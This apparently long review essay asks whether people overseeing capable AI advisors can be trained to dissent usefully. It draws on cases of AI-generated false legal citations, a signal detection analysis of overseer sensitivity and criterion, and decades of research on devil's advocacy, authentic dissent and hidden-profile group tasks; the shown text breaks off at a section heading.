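# Can human overseers be trained to dissent from capable AI advisors?

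## Dissent from an AI advisor and how to score it

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system's output and steps in when something is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task, and they judge it by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to Langer, Lazar and Baum's summary of the article, overseers should stay aware of their own tendency to overtrust AI and override its outputs when necessary.

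How anyone acquires that ability is less clear. Some proposals draw on older attempts to stop groups and institutions from agreeing too easily. They would train or require people to argue against the answer they are given. Here, the overseer is the person who must accept, reject or escalate an AI output, and the advisor is the system that produced it. The question is whether practicing dissent helps overseers reject the advisor's wrong answers without also rejecting the right ones.

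### A quotation that was not in the case

In April 2025 the plaintiff's lawyers in an insurance dispute sent a ten-page brief to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge. The federal court for central California had appointed Wilner to settle arguments over which documents the insurer could withhold. About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, according to Wilner's order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), and at least two of the authorities did not exist. A lawyer at one firm had used AI to write an outline and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who did not know AI had produced it. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

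One passage quoted words that do not appear in the opinion it cited, *National Steel Products Co. v. Superior Court*, a real 1985 California decision on when an insurer's internal files are privileged. The citation had a volume and page number, and the quotation read like something a judge would write and strongly supported the plaintiff's side. This is a subtle error, meaning a wrong output that looks right to a competent reader who does not check it independently.

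Wilner caught the problem almost by accident. According to the order, Wilner was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities and looked them up to learn more, without suspecting AI. Wilner then asked the lawyers about two citations, and later that day they sent back a revised brief that omitted those two but still contained about half a dozen AI errors. By Wilner's own account, the bogus material almost ended up in a judicial order.

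People have missed similar errors in other fields. The Verge reported that a 2024 paper introducing Google's medical model Med-Gemini referred to the "basilar ganglia" instead of the basal ganglia, and that nobody at Google caught the mistake, which Google calls a misspelling. In Britain, a police intelligence report gave the date and competition of a football match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham. Commsrisk quotes Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, pointing out that the two clubs have never met. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the head of the force eventually traced the match to Microsoft Copilot. Readers can easily miss an error that supports what they already think, and the home secretary said that "confirmation bias" had shaped the force's recommendation to ban Maccabi's fans.

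### Why people stop checking a good advisor

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. Overseers can develop it through experience with a good advisor, not only through laziness. If the advisor is right 99 times in 100, an overseer who checks every output has an even chance of finding no errors in the first 69, in which case every check will have seemed like wasted effort.

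Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, note that language models present invented content in the same fluent, confident prose as true content, so the usual signs of an unreliable answer are missing. They also point out that people may accept an output because they lack the time or attention to verify it. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that some organisations set productivity targets that reward quick acceptance.

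Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people who accept every suggestion from an accurate system can perform very well without exercising any judgment. Grading overseers on the share of their final answers that are right will therefore give high marks to those who approve everything.

### Where an objection can come from

Authentic dissent is disagreement from someone who believes the dissenting view. For example, a radiologist dissents authentically when they read a scan differently from the software and say so. A devil's advocate argues against a conclusion because someone assigned them that role, whatever they privately believe.

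A procedure can also generate challenges when nobody disagrees at the outset. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the analyst scores each piece of evidence against several hypotheses and favours the one with the least evidence against it. Software designers use much smaller procedures, such as making users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function; a plainer name is "forcing prompt". An organisation can also set up a red cell, a standing unit whose job is to challenge the organisation's conclusions.

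An objection's value as evidence depends on which of these produced it. Something in the scan has usually prompted the radiologist to disagree, so the disagreement itself is a reason to look again. A devil's advocate told to attack every recommendation will attack the right ones as readily as the wrong ones, so the attack itself is no evidence that a recommendation is wrong. Any benefit has to come from what people find out while making or answering the argument, such as that a citation doesn't exist. Much the same is true of a procedure that everyone must follow on every case. A red cell's objection is evidence in itself only if the cell chooses its targets.

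### Four outcomes

Any single decision by an overseer ends in one of four ways.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor is wrong | Miss (overreliance) | Detection |
| Advisor is right | Correct acceptance | False alarm (underreliance) |

The detection rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. Both are necessary because a person who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, warn that a test which scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. Their remedy is to place true but surprising statements next to the planted errors and to mark people down for changing them.

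Researchers face two complications when they fill in the table. The first is that language model outputs are often partly right, so someone has to choose the unit to score. The *Lacey* brief counts as a single miss by the lawyers who filed it if it is scored as a whole, but as 27 separate decisions if it is scored by citation. The second is how to account for what the overseer thought before seeing the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could revise. Some researchers then drop every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains, nobody can tell whether such a person relied on the AI or simply had the same opinion. Dropping these cases is sensible in a study of influence but a bad way to study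 oversight, since an error that the person and the AI both make still gets through, and subtle errors are likely to be of that kind.

People can also defer too little to AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. They dissented often, but the difference of only 14 percentage points shows that they were not very good at telling wrong advice from right.

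### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory gives a standard way to separate those two things. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for AI oversight. In this framework, the overseer forms an impression of how suspicious each output looks. These impressions vary around a higher average for wrong outputs than for right ones, and in the basic model both follow bell curves of the same width. The overseer objects whenever the impression passes some threshold.

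Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the overseer cannot tell wrong from right at all. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the overseer needs a good deal of doubt before objecting, and a negative c means that the overseer objects readily. Both come straight from the two rates:

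d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point that has that proportion of the area under the bell curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the average. Half the area lies to the left of the average, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the average, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. If shown one right and one wrong output side by side, an overseer with d' = 1 would pick out the wrong one about 76% of the time, and an overseer with d' = 2 would do so about 92% of the time.

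Berger and colleagues reverse the labels used in the table above, so in their figures a "hit" means following correct advice and a negative c means readiness to accept advice. When the labels are switched to match the table, their pooled rates for cases of disagreement give a d' of only about 0.4 and a c of about −0.6.

The *Lacey* brief is a toy example. Wilner's first reading flagged two of roughly nine bad citations and, as far as the order records, none of the 18 good ones. A false alarm rate of zero would make z infinite, which happens very often when there are few errors to find. Peh and colleagues use the standard correction, which adds a half to each count and one to each total. That makes H 2.5 out of 10 and F 0.5 out of 19, which gives a d' and a c both near 1.3. One brief is far too little for a serious estimate, but these scores fit a familiar pattern in which the reviewer has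 some ability to spot a bad citation and objects only when the evidence is strong.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar split in terms of payoffs. They imagine a perfectly rational person who follows the AI exactly as often as the real participant did, but always on the best-chosen cases. Discrimination loss is the gap in payoff between this person and the real participant. Reliance loss is the gap between this person and the best achievable score, and it comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. An advantage of their method is that it weights mistakes by lost payoff, so siding with the wrong party hardly counts when the human and the AI were about equally likely to be right.

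### What training in dissent could do

The hoped-for result is sharper detection. After training, the overseer notices things that used to slip by, and d' rises.

Training could also lower c without changing d'. The overseer then objects more often to right and wrong outputs alike. This catches more errors, so a trainer who counts only caught errors will think the training worked. Critics have raised this possibility about games that teach people to spot misinformation, and it is a natural suspicion about any course that tells people to be more critical. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) draws the same distinction for overseers that are themselves language models. It separates a "gullibility" effect, where a show of rigour in the advisor's work makes errors harder to catch and lowers sensitivity, from an "over-skepticism" effect, where more visible steps invite more doubt and move the criterion towards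 rejection.

The remaining possibility is that arguing against the advisor makes an overseer more confident in a wrong answer, which d' and c do not measure. An overseer who lacks the knowledge to make good arguments against the answer may find their own arguments weak and accept the answer with more confidence than before. In this pattern, which can be called rationalised deference, the detection rate stays flat while confidence in the accepted wrong answers rises. To detect it, researchers have to record how sure people are about each decision and separately analyse the cases where the advisor was wrong. A rise in average confidence proves little, since confidence in right answers should rise if the training works. The added confidence does harm because someone who is 90% sure of an answer probably won't ask a colleague, as they might have at 60%.

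Real training could of course do several of these things at once.

### A thousand outputs

To compare the first two results, suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs from an advisor that is right 95% of the time, so 50 outputs are wrong. The overseer starts with d' = 1 and c = 1. One kind of training lowers c to 0, and another raises d' to 2 without changing the false alarm rate.

| | H | F | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Share of objections that are justified |
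|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (d' = 1, c = 1) | 31% | 7% | 15.4 | 63.5 | 20% |
| More objection (d' = 1, c = 0) | 69% | 31% | 34.6 | 293.1 | 11% |
| Sharper detection (d' = 2, same F) | 69% | 7% | 34.6 | 63.5 | 35% |

Overseers catch about 19 more errors after either kind of training. Training that shifts their criterion also adds about 230 false alarms, or 12 for each additional catch, while training that increases their sensitivity adds none. An evaluation that reported only the detection rate would not show this difference.

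(One trap for the unwary: in the bottom row c works out at 0.5, although the overseer is exactly as willing as before to reject a right output. The midpoint between the curves has moved because the curves are further apart. A fall in c alongside a rise in d' need not mean that people have become trigger-happy, and it is worth looking at F directly.)

A more accurate advisor, one that is right 99% of the time, makes only 10 errors in the thousand. The same move from c = 1 to c = 0 then catches about four more errors and raises about 239 more false alarms, or roughly 62 per extra catch. Medical screening has the same problem. von Felten and colleagues give the standard example of a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. When 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result have it. Errors by a strong advisor are also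 rare, so most objections to it will be wrong even when the person objecting has some skill.

This can make experimental results misleading, because researchers may make the advisor wrong much more often than a deployed system would be, to get enough errors to analyse. If half the outputs in a study are wrong, moving c from 1 to 0 raises the overseer's overall accuracy from 62% to 69%, and the training looks successful. When the same people work with the advisor that is right 95% of the time, the same shift lowers their accuracy from 90% to 69%, compared with 95% if they accepted every output.

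### When more dissent pays

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but missing an error is often much worse than rejecting a good answer. A rule for when extra dissent is worthwhile therefore needs to weight each kind of mistake by how much harm it does.

Let p be the advisor's accuracy. A fraction 1 − p of outputs are wrong, and the overseer misses a share 1 − H of those. A fraction p are right, and the overseer rejects a share F of those. The expected cost per output is then

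(1 − p) × (1 − H) × cost of a miss + p × F × cost of a false alarm

Training that raises H and F lowers the first term and raises the second. It pays only if the saving is larger than the added expense:

(1 − p) × gain in H × cost of a miss > p × gain in F × cost of a false alarm

In the example, H rises by 0.38 and F by 0.24. With a 95% accurate advisor, the extra objections are worthwhile only if a miss does at least 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold is 62 times at 99% accuracy and about 630 times at 99.9%. Some jobs meet these thresholds. Approving a drug dose might, if a false alarm causes only a two-minute delay, but checking marketing copy surely does not. The threshold rises each time the advisor becomes more accurate, so a habit of dissent that was useful with last year's system may do more harm than good with its successor.

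The same reasoning gives the best threshold for objecting. In Peh and colleagues' formula, the evidence needed for an objection grows with the odds that the output is right and shrinks as misses become more harmful relative to false alarms. If the two mistakes are equally harmful and the advisor is right 95% of the time, the overseer should object only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to appear if the output is wrong as if it is right. At that threshold, someone with d' = 1 would catch fewer than one error in a hundred, which is effectively rubber-stamping. Someone with d' = 2 would catch about a third of the errors, with a false alarm rate under 1%. The right amount of dissent therefore depends on how well overseers can tell good output from bad, and they should learn to do that before being told to object more.

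### When an objection triggers a second look

An objection often doesn't have to block the AI's output, though everything above assumes that it does. Gaube and colleagues list flagging a case and escalating a decision among the available interventions, alongside correcting an output or halting the process. Wilner's first objection in *Lacey* was an email to the lawyers. If the two citations had been genuine, the false alarm would have taken up a few minutes of somebody's time.

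If an objection sends the output to a second reviewer who is always right, a false alarm only adds one unnecessary review. In the 95% example, the lower criterion produces about 249 additional reviews and 19 additional catches, so the extra dissent is worthwhile whenever catching an error is worth more than 13 reviews, as it easily is in medicine or law. At 99% accuracy, catching one more error takes about 63 reviews, which many organisations would still accept for serious decisions if they had enough reviewers.

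Second reviewers are not always right, though, and the full rule has to allow for it. Let h be the share of justified objections that the second reviewer upholds, and f the share of unjustified ones. More dissent then pays if

(1 − p) × gain in H × (h × cost of a miss − cost of a review) > p × gain in F × (f × cost of a false alarm + cost of a review)

A simulation by Berger and colleagues gives some evidence on h and f. In it, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. When the first person disagreed with the AI, the second also rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and in 29% of the cases where it was right. At those rates, the 19 extra catches in the example would shrink to about nine, and the 230 extra false alarms to about 67. The number of wrongly rejected outputs per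 extra catch would fall from 12 to between seven and eight, but the reviews would add work. These estimates are rough because the AI systems in the simulation's datasets were right only 77% of the time and the tasks were two-way choices.

Overall, the scheme was still about 4.5 percentage points more accurate across the ten datasets than giving people the AI's advice and letting them decide. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. But its advantage came from cases where the AI was right and the tiebreaker confirmed it. When the AI was wrong, the scheme did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice-taking, because people judging those cases on their own often made the same wrong choice as the AI. Even when the first person had rightly disagreed with the AI, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 53% of the time. A second reader may therefore overturn a justified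 objection if they only judge the case afresh. Seeing what prompted the objection, such as a citation that nobody can find, gives them stronger evidence to judge by.

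## Group experiments on assigned and authentic dissent

Management researchers were asking people to argue against plans long before anyone had to check a language model's work. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies since 1969, when a paper by Richard Mason argued for challenging a company's strategy through organised debate. The experiments mostly used students, while practising managers took part in the case and field studies. The groups had no AI advisor, but they faced a similar problem because they had a plausible recommendation and little reason to doubt it.

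### Critique and counter-plan

Researchers have mostly tested two methods, one of which is devil's advocacy. One side writes a recommendation and lists the assumptions behind it. The other side attacks both but doesn't have to propose anything better. The first side then revises the recommendation, and the exchange continues until everyone can accept the result.

Dialectical inquiry demands more work from critics than devil's advocacy does, because they must argue for a full counter-plan. They reverse the assumptions behind the first plan and build a rival recommendation on the reversed assumptions. The two sides debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep, and then write a final plan together. Suppose a retailer wants to open shops abroad because it assumes foreign customers will like the same products. A devil's advocate would question the evidence for that assumption, while a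 critic using dialectical inquiry would assume that foreign customers want something different and argue for an alternative, such as licensing the brand to local firms.

Experimenters usually compare these methods with one of two alternatives. In the consensus approach, members talk freely and look for an answer that everybody can support. In the expert approach, participants receive a planner's recommendation without any critique of it, much like an overseer who receives an AI's answer.

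Participants don't always make the arguments themselves. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, Schwenk (1984) gave people a company case with an expert's view, a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical debate, in writing or on videotape. They then produced their own strategies. Fjermestad separates such passive studies from those in which participants make the arguments, and finds that the type of participation affects the results. Passive studies test the effects of being shown a challenge, so they provide little evidence about training someone to make one.

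### Better plans, according to the raters

*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) is the best-known comparison of groups whose members did the arguing themselves. Groups using either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups did. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept their group's decision and more eager to keep working together.

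A group can look good simply because one member is good, so Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared groups with their own members working alone. With either method of organised conflict, the group's recommendations and assumptions were significantly better than the average of those its members produced alone. This is a fairly weak test, since a group could beat the average by adopting its best member's work.

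Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier laboratory results supported devil's advocacy over the expert approach and gave less clear support to dialectical inquiry. *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reported a later experiment in which groups using devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or relying on an expert.

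Research has not fully settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, although these groups took longer to plan. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments with a business game, one of which used experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry left players better positioned for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did, and they liked it more. Overall, Fjermestad interprets the experiments as favouring devil's advocacy and the field cases as favouring dialectical inquiry.

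The bigger problem for oversight is that these studies rely on raters to judge which plans are better, because a business case has no answer key. Raters may well reward a plan that considers more options and defends its assumptions carefully, whether or not it would have made money. An overseer has to catch wrong outputs even when they would impress a rater.

In the early experiments with the most objective scoring, Richard Cosier and colleagues asked people to predict financial figures, such as the ratio of a company's share price to its earnings, from other facts about the company. The predictions could be checked against the actual figures. Dialectical inquiry did no better than devil's advocacy or an unchallenged expert, and sometimes did worse. But Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that results in this kind of experiment depend on the order in which people see the material, and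 doubted that the experiments had put either method into practice properly. The versions of the methods used in these experiments were disputed more than those in other early work.

### The same words from a believer and a role-player

All these comparisons were between organised disagreement and little or no disagreement. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues instead asked whether an assigned critic has the same effect as a person who really disagrees.

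Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes the first of two 2001 studies. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments from three other people, which the experimenters had written in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two of the others also favoured a low award. The third, person B, either agreed with them or argued for a high award. When B dissented, the experimenters led participants to believe either that this was B's true opinion or that they had asked B to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

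Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts and separated the participant's own from those that paraphrased the material or other people's comments. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that people who heard the devil's advocate mainly thought of ways to support their original view, which psychologists call bolstering. The devil's advocate did not stimulate the more wide-ranging thought that the researchers hoped dissent would produce.

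Listeners have good reason to discount an objection that the advocate had to make. But these listeners went further and bolstered their own side, even though the advocate's argument was just as good as the sincere dissenter's.

One possible explanation was that participants didn't know what the advocate really thought. In the second study, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers therefore varied what participants knew about the advocate's own view. Some knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some didn't know either way. Authentic dissent led to more and better solutions than any of these three conditions.

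The most interesting of these is the advocate who agreed with the assigned position. This advocate believes the argument, and the listener knows it, but the advocate was still asked to make it. That remaining difference from an authentic dissenter was apparently enough to weaken the effect of the dissent. If that holds more widely, an organisation can't fix the problem just by assigning dissent to its most sceptical employee.

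Both experiments measured listeners' thoughts or proposals, not their accuracy. A compensation case has no single correct award, and someone who thinks of ten considerations may choose worse than someone who thinks of two good ones. Bolstering looks like a possible first step towards rationalised deference, where a person challenges a wrong answer and ends up more confident in it. To show that this happens, researchers would need confidence ratings on a task where they know which first views are wrong.

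### Managers and losing investments

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in 67 groups of three. Each participant first chose an alternative alone. The experimenters then formed some groups whose members all agreed and others that were split two to one. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate, which allowed a direct comparison of the effects of authentic and assigned dissent.

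The researchers measured whether groups searching for further information favoured evidence for the alternative they already preferred. Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than devil's advocacy did. The researchers identified confidence as an important step between disagreement and less biased search. Presumably, when a colleague disagrees, people become less sure of their first choice and so more willing to read the case against it. If so, an exercise that doesn't affect their confidence would not change what they choose to read.

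Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used a similar design to study why groups keep putting money into a failing course of action. Members first said how they would divide money between two alternatives. The experimenters again formed groups that agreed or disagreed, with or without a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate. This suggests that a devil's advocate works best when someone in the group already has doubts, perhaps because that person then feels permitted to speak.

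Even so, less escalation isn't always an improvement. Some losing investments recover, and the researchers discuss whether the groups' behaviour was rational. As with overseers, a group that pulls out sooner may have become better at recognising failures, or it may just need less evidence before it abandons any investment.

### Choosing a pilot

Researchers testing whether dissent makes groups more accurate need a task with a right answer that the group is likely to miss. Garold Stasser and William Titus devised such a task, now known as a hidden profile, in 1985. Some facts go to every member and others to only one. Each member's facts point to a wrong choice, and the right one becomes clear only when members pool what they know.

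Something similar can happen in oversight. A doctor may learn something from talking with a patient that was never entered into the diagnostic software. The software's answer then looks reasonable given its inputs, and an error goes uncaught unless the doctor takes the missing fact into account.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The full set of facts gave candidate C seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others four good and six bad. But each member saw only six facts about each candidate, with three good and three bad for C, and four good and two bad for each of the others. Of 83 students given one of these partial sets of facts, only 11% picked C, compared with 87% of the 71 students who saw all the facts.

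Participants studied their sheets, wrote down which candidate they preferred and handed everything in. The experimenters then formed groups with particular patterns of agreement. They told every group that members held some unique information and that one candidate was clearly the best. They entered those who chose correctly into a prize draw.

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups | Chose the right pilot |
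|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one favoured the right candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Groups that disagreed made better decisions even when every member's opinion was wrong. They talked for about 26 minutes on average, against 15 for groups that agreed from the start, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. The facts they repeated were also less skewed towards those that everybody already knew or that supported the speaker's own preference. How much they discussed candidate C statistically accounted for their better decisions. In one group where everyone agreed, the members compared preferences, found that they matched and stopped without mentioning a single fact about any candidate.

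The gain from wrong dissenters rests on 12 successes in 46 groups against 2 in 28 (p = 0.044), so the true effect could be quite small. Random choice would have picked the right pilot 25% of the time, almost exactly the rate that the groups with wrong dissenters achieved. Disagreement among people who were all wrong seems to have freed groups from a shared mistake without giving them much skill at finding the answer. Random choice is a harsh comparison, though, because standard models of group choice predict that a group will nearly always pick an option that at least one member wanted at the outset, and no one in these groups had wanted C, the right pilot.

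The larger increase, from 26% to 62%, occurred when a group included a member who already favoured the right candidate, C. These members had no more facts than their colleagues and couldn't prove their case when the discussion began. Their groups didn't talk longer or in a less biased way than other groups with disagreement, but these members kept C in the conversation, and the evidence for C came out. For oversight, this suggests that sensitivity, or noticing something real, is much more valuable in a dissenter than mere readiness to object.

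The design can't measure the harm that readiness might do. In every group without a supporter of C, all the starting preferences were wrong, so abandoning them could only help. The groups with all the facts mostly started with the right answer, but nobody tested whether a stubborn dissenter would have talked them out of it. Hidden profiles therefore measure something like a detection rate but not the false alarm rate, which is a serious gap when the advisor is usually right.

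Earlier results were less encouraging. In Stasser and Titus's original experiment, 12% of the groups meant to disagree found the answer, compared with 24% of the groups meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues blame the method, which was to hand out facts that were supposed to produce particular preferences. The intended pattern appeared in at most 15 of 57 groups.

### Training groups to share what they know

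Disagreement can't always be arranged in advance, so *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) tested whether training could produce the benefits of disagreement. Thirty groups of three, mostly university students, worked on a modified version of the pilot task. One type of training warned against favouring information that everyone already had, and another against clinging to a first preference.

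In the second type, each person first built a jigsaw house alone, in red, green or yellow. The group then received pieces in six colours and had to build the house together, but could finish it only in pink, which nobody had used. The experimenter explained the parallel with group decisions, went through an example about choosing a holiday and asked participants to recall similar situations from their own lives.

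Both types of training led groups to bring more facts into the discussion, and the pink house exercise made people less biased towards their first preference, in what they said and in how they weighed evidence. But members didn't clearly remember more facts afterwards, and groups still tended to repeat and remember the facts that everyone already had, which was the habit the first type of training was meant to break. Trained groups also didn't choose better pilots. Real disagreement improved decisions only among the untrained groups, and the evidence for this was weak. With five groups in each condition, Klocke could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

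Klocke also found that the number of facts a group discussed was almost unrelated to whether it decided well. Groups did better when their members gave weight to unfamiliar facts and to facts that went against their own preference. The number of objections graduates raise may therefore be a poor measure of a dissent course, because people can learn to raise more considerations and still make the same decisions.

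### An advocate in a murder mystery

Unlike the two pilot experiments, *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) used a devil's advocate. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had previously tried the technique in groups whose members held different information. The groups worked on a murder mystery that Stasser had developed. Roberto (2012) explains that people who combined the clues correctly could name the culprit and clear the other suspects, and that individuals had outperformed groups in Stasser's own work. In the 2013 experiment, some groups discussed the mystery freely, while others had one member who was instructed to question assumptions, probe the group's thinking and encourage people to think differently.

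Groups with an advocate made better decisions. This is the most direct evidence that assigned dissent can help a group reach a right answer, rather than a plan that raters like. These groups also had more affective conflict (personal friction), and Waddell and colleagues recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive argument.

Two details limit how far these findings apply to oversight. First, the advocate was told to ask questions as much as to oppose a conclusion, and a question such as "what else do we know about the gardener?" may draw out a hidden clue without any dissent. An overseer working alone with an AI has no colleagues holding such clues. Second, Waddell and colleagues expect a smaller benefit when the hidden profile is stronger, meaning that the facts each person holds point more firmly to the wrong answer. Subtle errors by a capable advisor probably resemble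 strong hidden profiles, since nearly everything the overseer reads supports them. Klocke also lists a procedure related to the advocate role among the interventions that failed to improve group decisions.

### Weaker than the real thing, better than nothing?

Some people cite this literature to show that devil's advocacy works, and others to show that it doesn't. Both have evidence because the studies use different comparisons and measure different outcomes.

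| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan | Assigned dissent with consensus | Rated quality | Assigned dissent better |
| Valacich and Schwenk | Devil's advocacy with an expert | Alternatives considered, rated quality | Devil's advocacy better |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Assigned with authentic dissent | Number and quality of solutions | Authentic dissent better |
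| Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey | Assigned with authentic dissent | Balance of information sought | Authentic dissent better |
| Greitemeyer and colleagues | Assigned and authentic dissent, alone and together | Escalation | Lower with both together |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Authentic dissent with agreement | Accuracy | Authentic dissent better |
| Waddell and colleagues | Assigned dissent with free discussion | Accuracy | Assigned dissent better |

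The two readings are compatible, because assigned dissent can be a poor substitute for authentic dissent and still be better than no dissent. The evidence that it is worse than authentic dissent is fairly consistent, but it comes from measures of thought and information search. No study in the table compares an assigned advocate with an authentic dissenter on a task with a right answer, so we can only guess how much accuracy a group loses by using a role-player.

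The evidence that assigned dissent beats no dissent is extensive when raters score the results but limited when the measure is accuracy. The advantage also depends on how much critical thinking the comparison group would do anyway. Consensus groups are often told to seek agreement, which makes them easy to outperform. An overseer who already checks citations has less to gain from a devil's advocate than a group that was about to vote without discussion.

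An employer can make an overseer more likely to disagree sincerely, though it can't order sincere disagreement. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest choosing committee members who already hold different opinions before they meet. The nearest equivalent in oversight is to have people judge a case before they see the AI's view, so that any disagreement is sincere. This works only if their independent judgment is good enough to be useful, which it may not be when the advisor is very capable.

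### What happens to the advocate

Most of this research is about the people who hear dissent, so much of it is hard to apply to a trained overseer, who would produce the dissent, often with no human audience. Nemeth's compensation experiment had no real advocate whose judgment could have changed, because the experimenters had written the arguments beforehand.

In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) had middle managers use these methods more than once. Members of groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy re-examined their own assumptions more than members of consensus groups did, and decisions improved with practice. The groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy contained both critics and defenders, so some of the rethinking could equally have come from the critics or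 from defenders who had just heard their plan criticised.

In the pilot experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues compared lone dissenters with the two-person majorities they faced. The dissenters brought up as many facts, showed no more bias and learned as much from the others. Arguing for a minority view made people no more closed-minded than being in the majority did. However, these dissenters were sincere. Members of a three-person group can also change sides several times before the end, which would make any difference harder to detect.

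Proponents of assigned dissent can also point to an investment firm described in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. After its staff decide to buy a stock, they spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and must then answer questions about it. The interviewee contrasts this with chatting about objections for ten minutes and calls it a kind of clone of authentic dissent, because writers who take the job seriously start to see the downside themselves. This explanation is plausible, but it is the interviewee's opinion about one firm, with no comparison to show whether the memos lead to better investments.

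The most direct evidence comes from debating. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international competitions that assign debaters to a side at random. Debaters came to believe facts that favoured their assigned side and grew more confident in its position, and an hour of hearing the other side's arguments didn't undo the effect. If overseers react the same way, arguing against an AI's answer will make them doubt it more. This is the opposite of rationalised deference, but it wouldn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The debaters' beliefs moved towards their assigned side regardless of which side it was, so an overseer who argues against every output would presumably come to doubt the right ones too.

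Debaters, though, are skilled at finding arguments and have no authority telling them that their side is wrong. Overseers who can find only weak objections may instead rationalise deferring to the AI. Which way they move probably depends on how much they know about the subject.

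## Experiments on considering the opposite and analysis of competing hypotheses

Most overseers have no colleague to argue with, so they would have to make the case against the advisor's answer themselves. Psychologists have studied simple instructions for getting people to do this since at least 1980. Richards Heuer, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), devised a much more elaborate method, analysis of competing hypotheses. The simple instructions have a better experimental record than Heuer's method, although they can make people more confident in a wrong view.

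### Asking how the answer could be wrong

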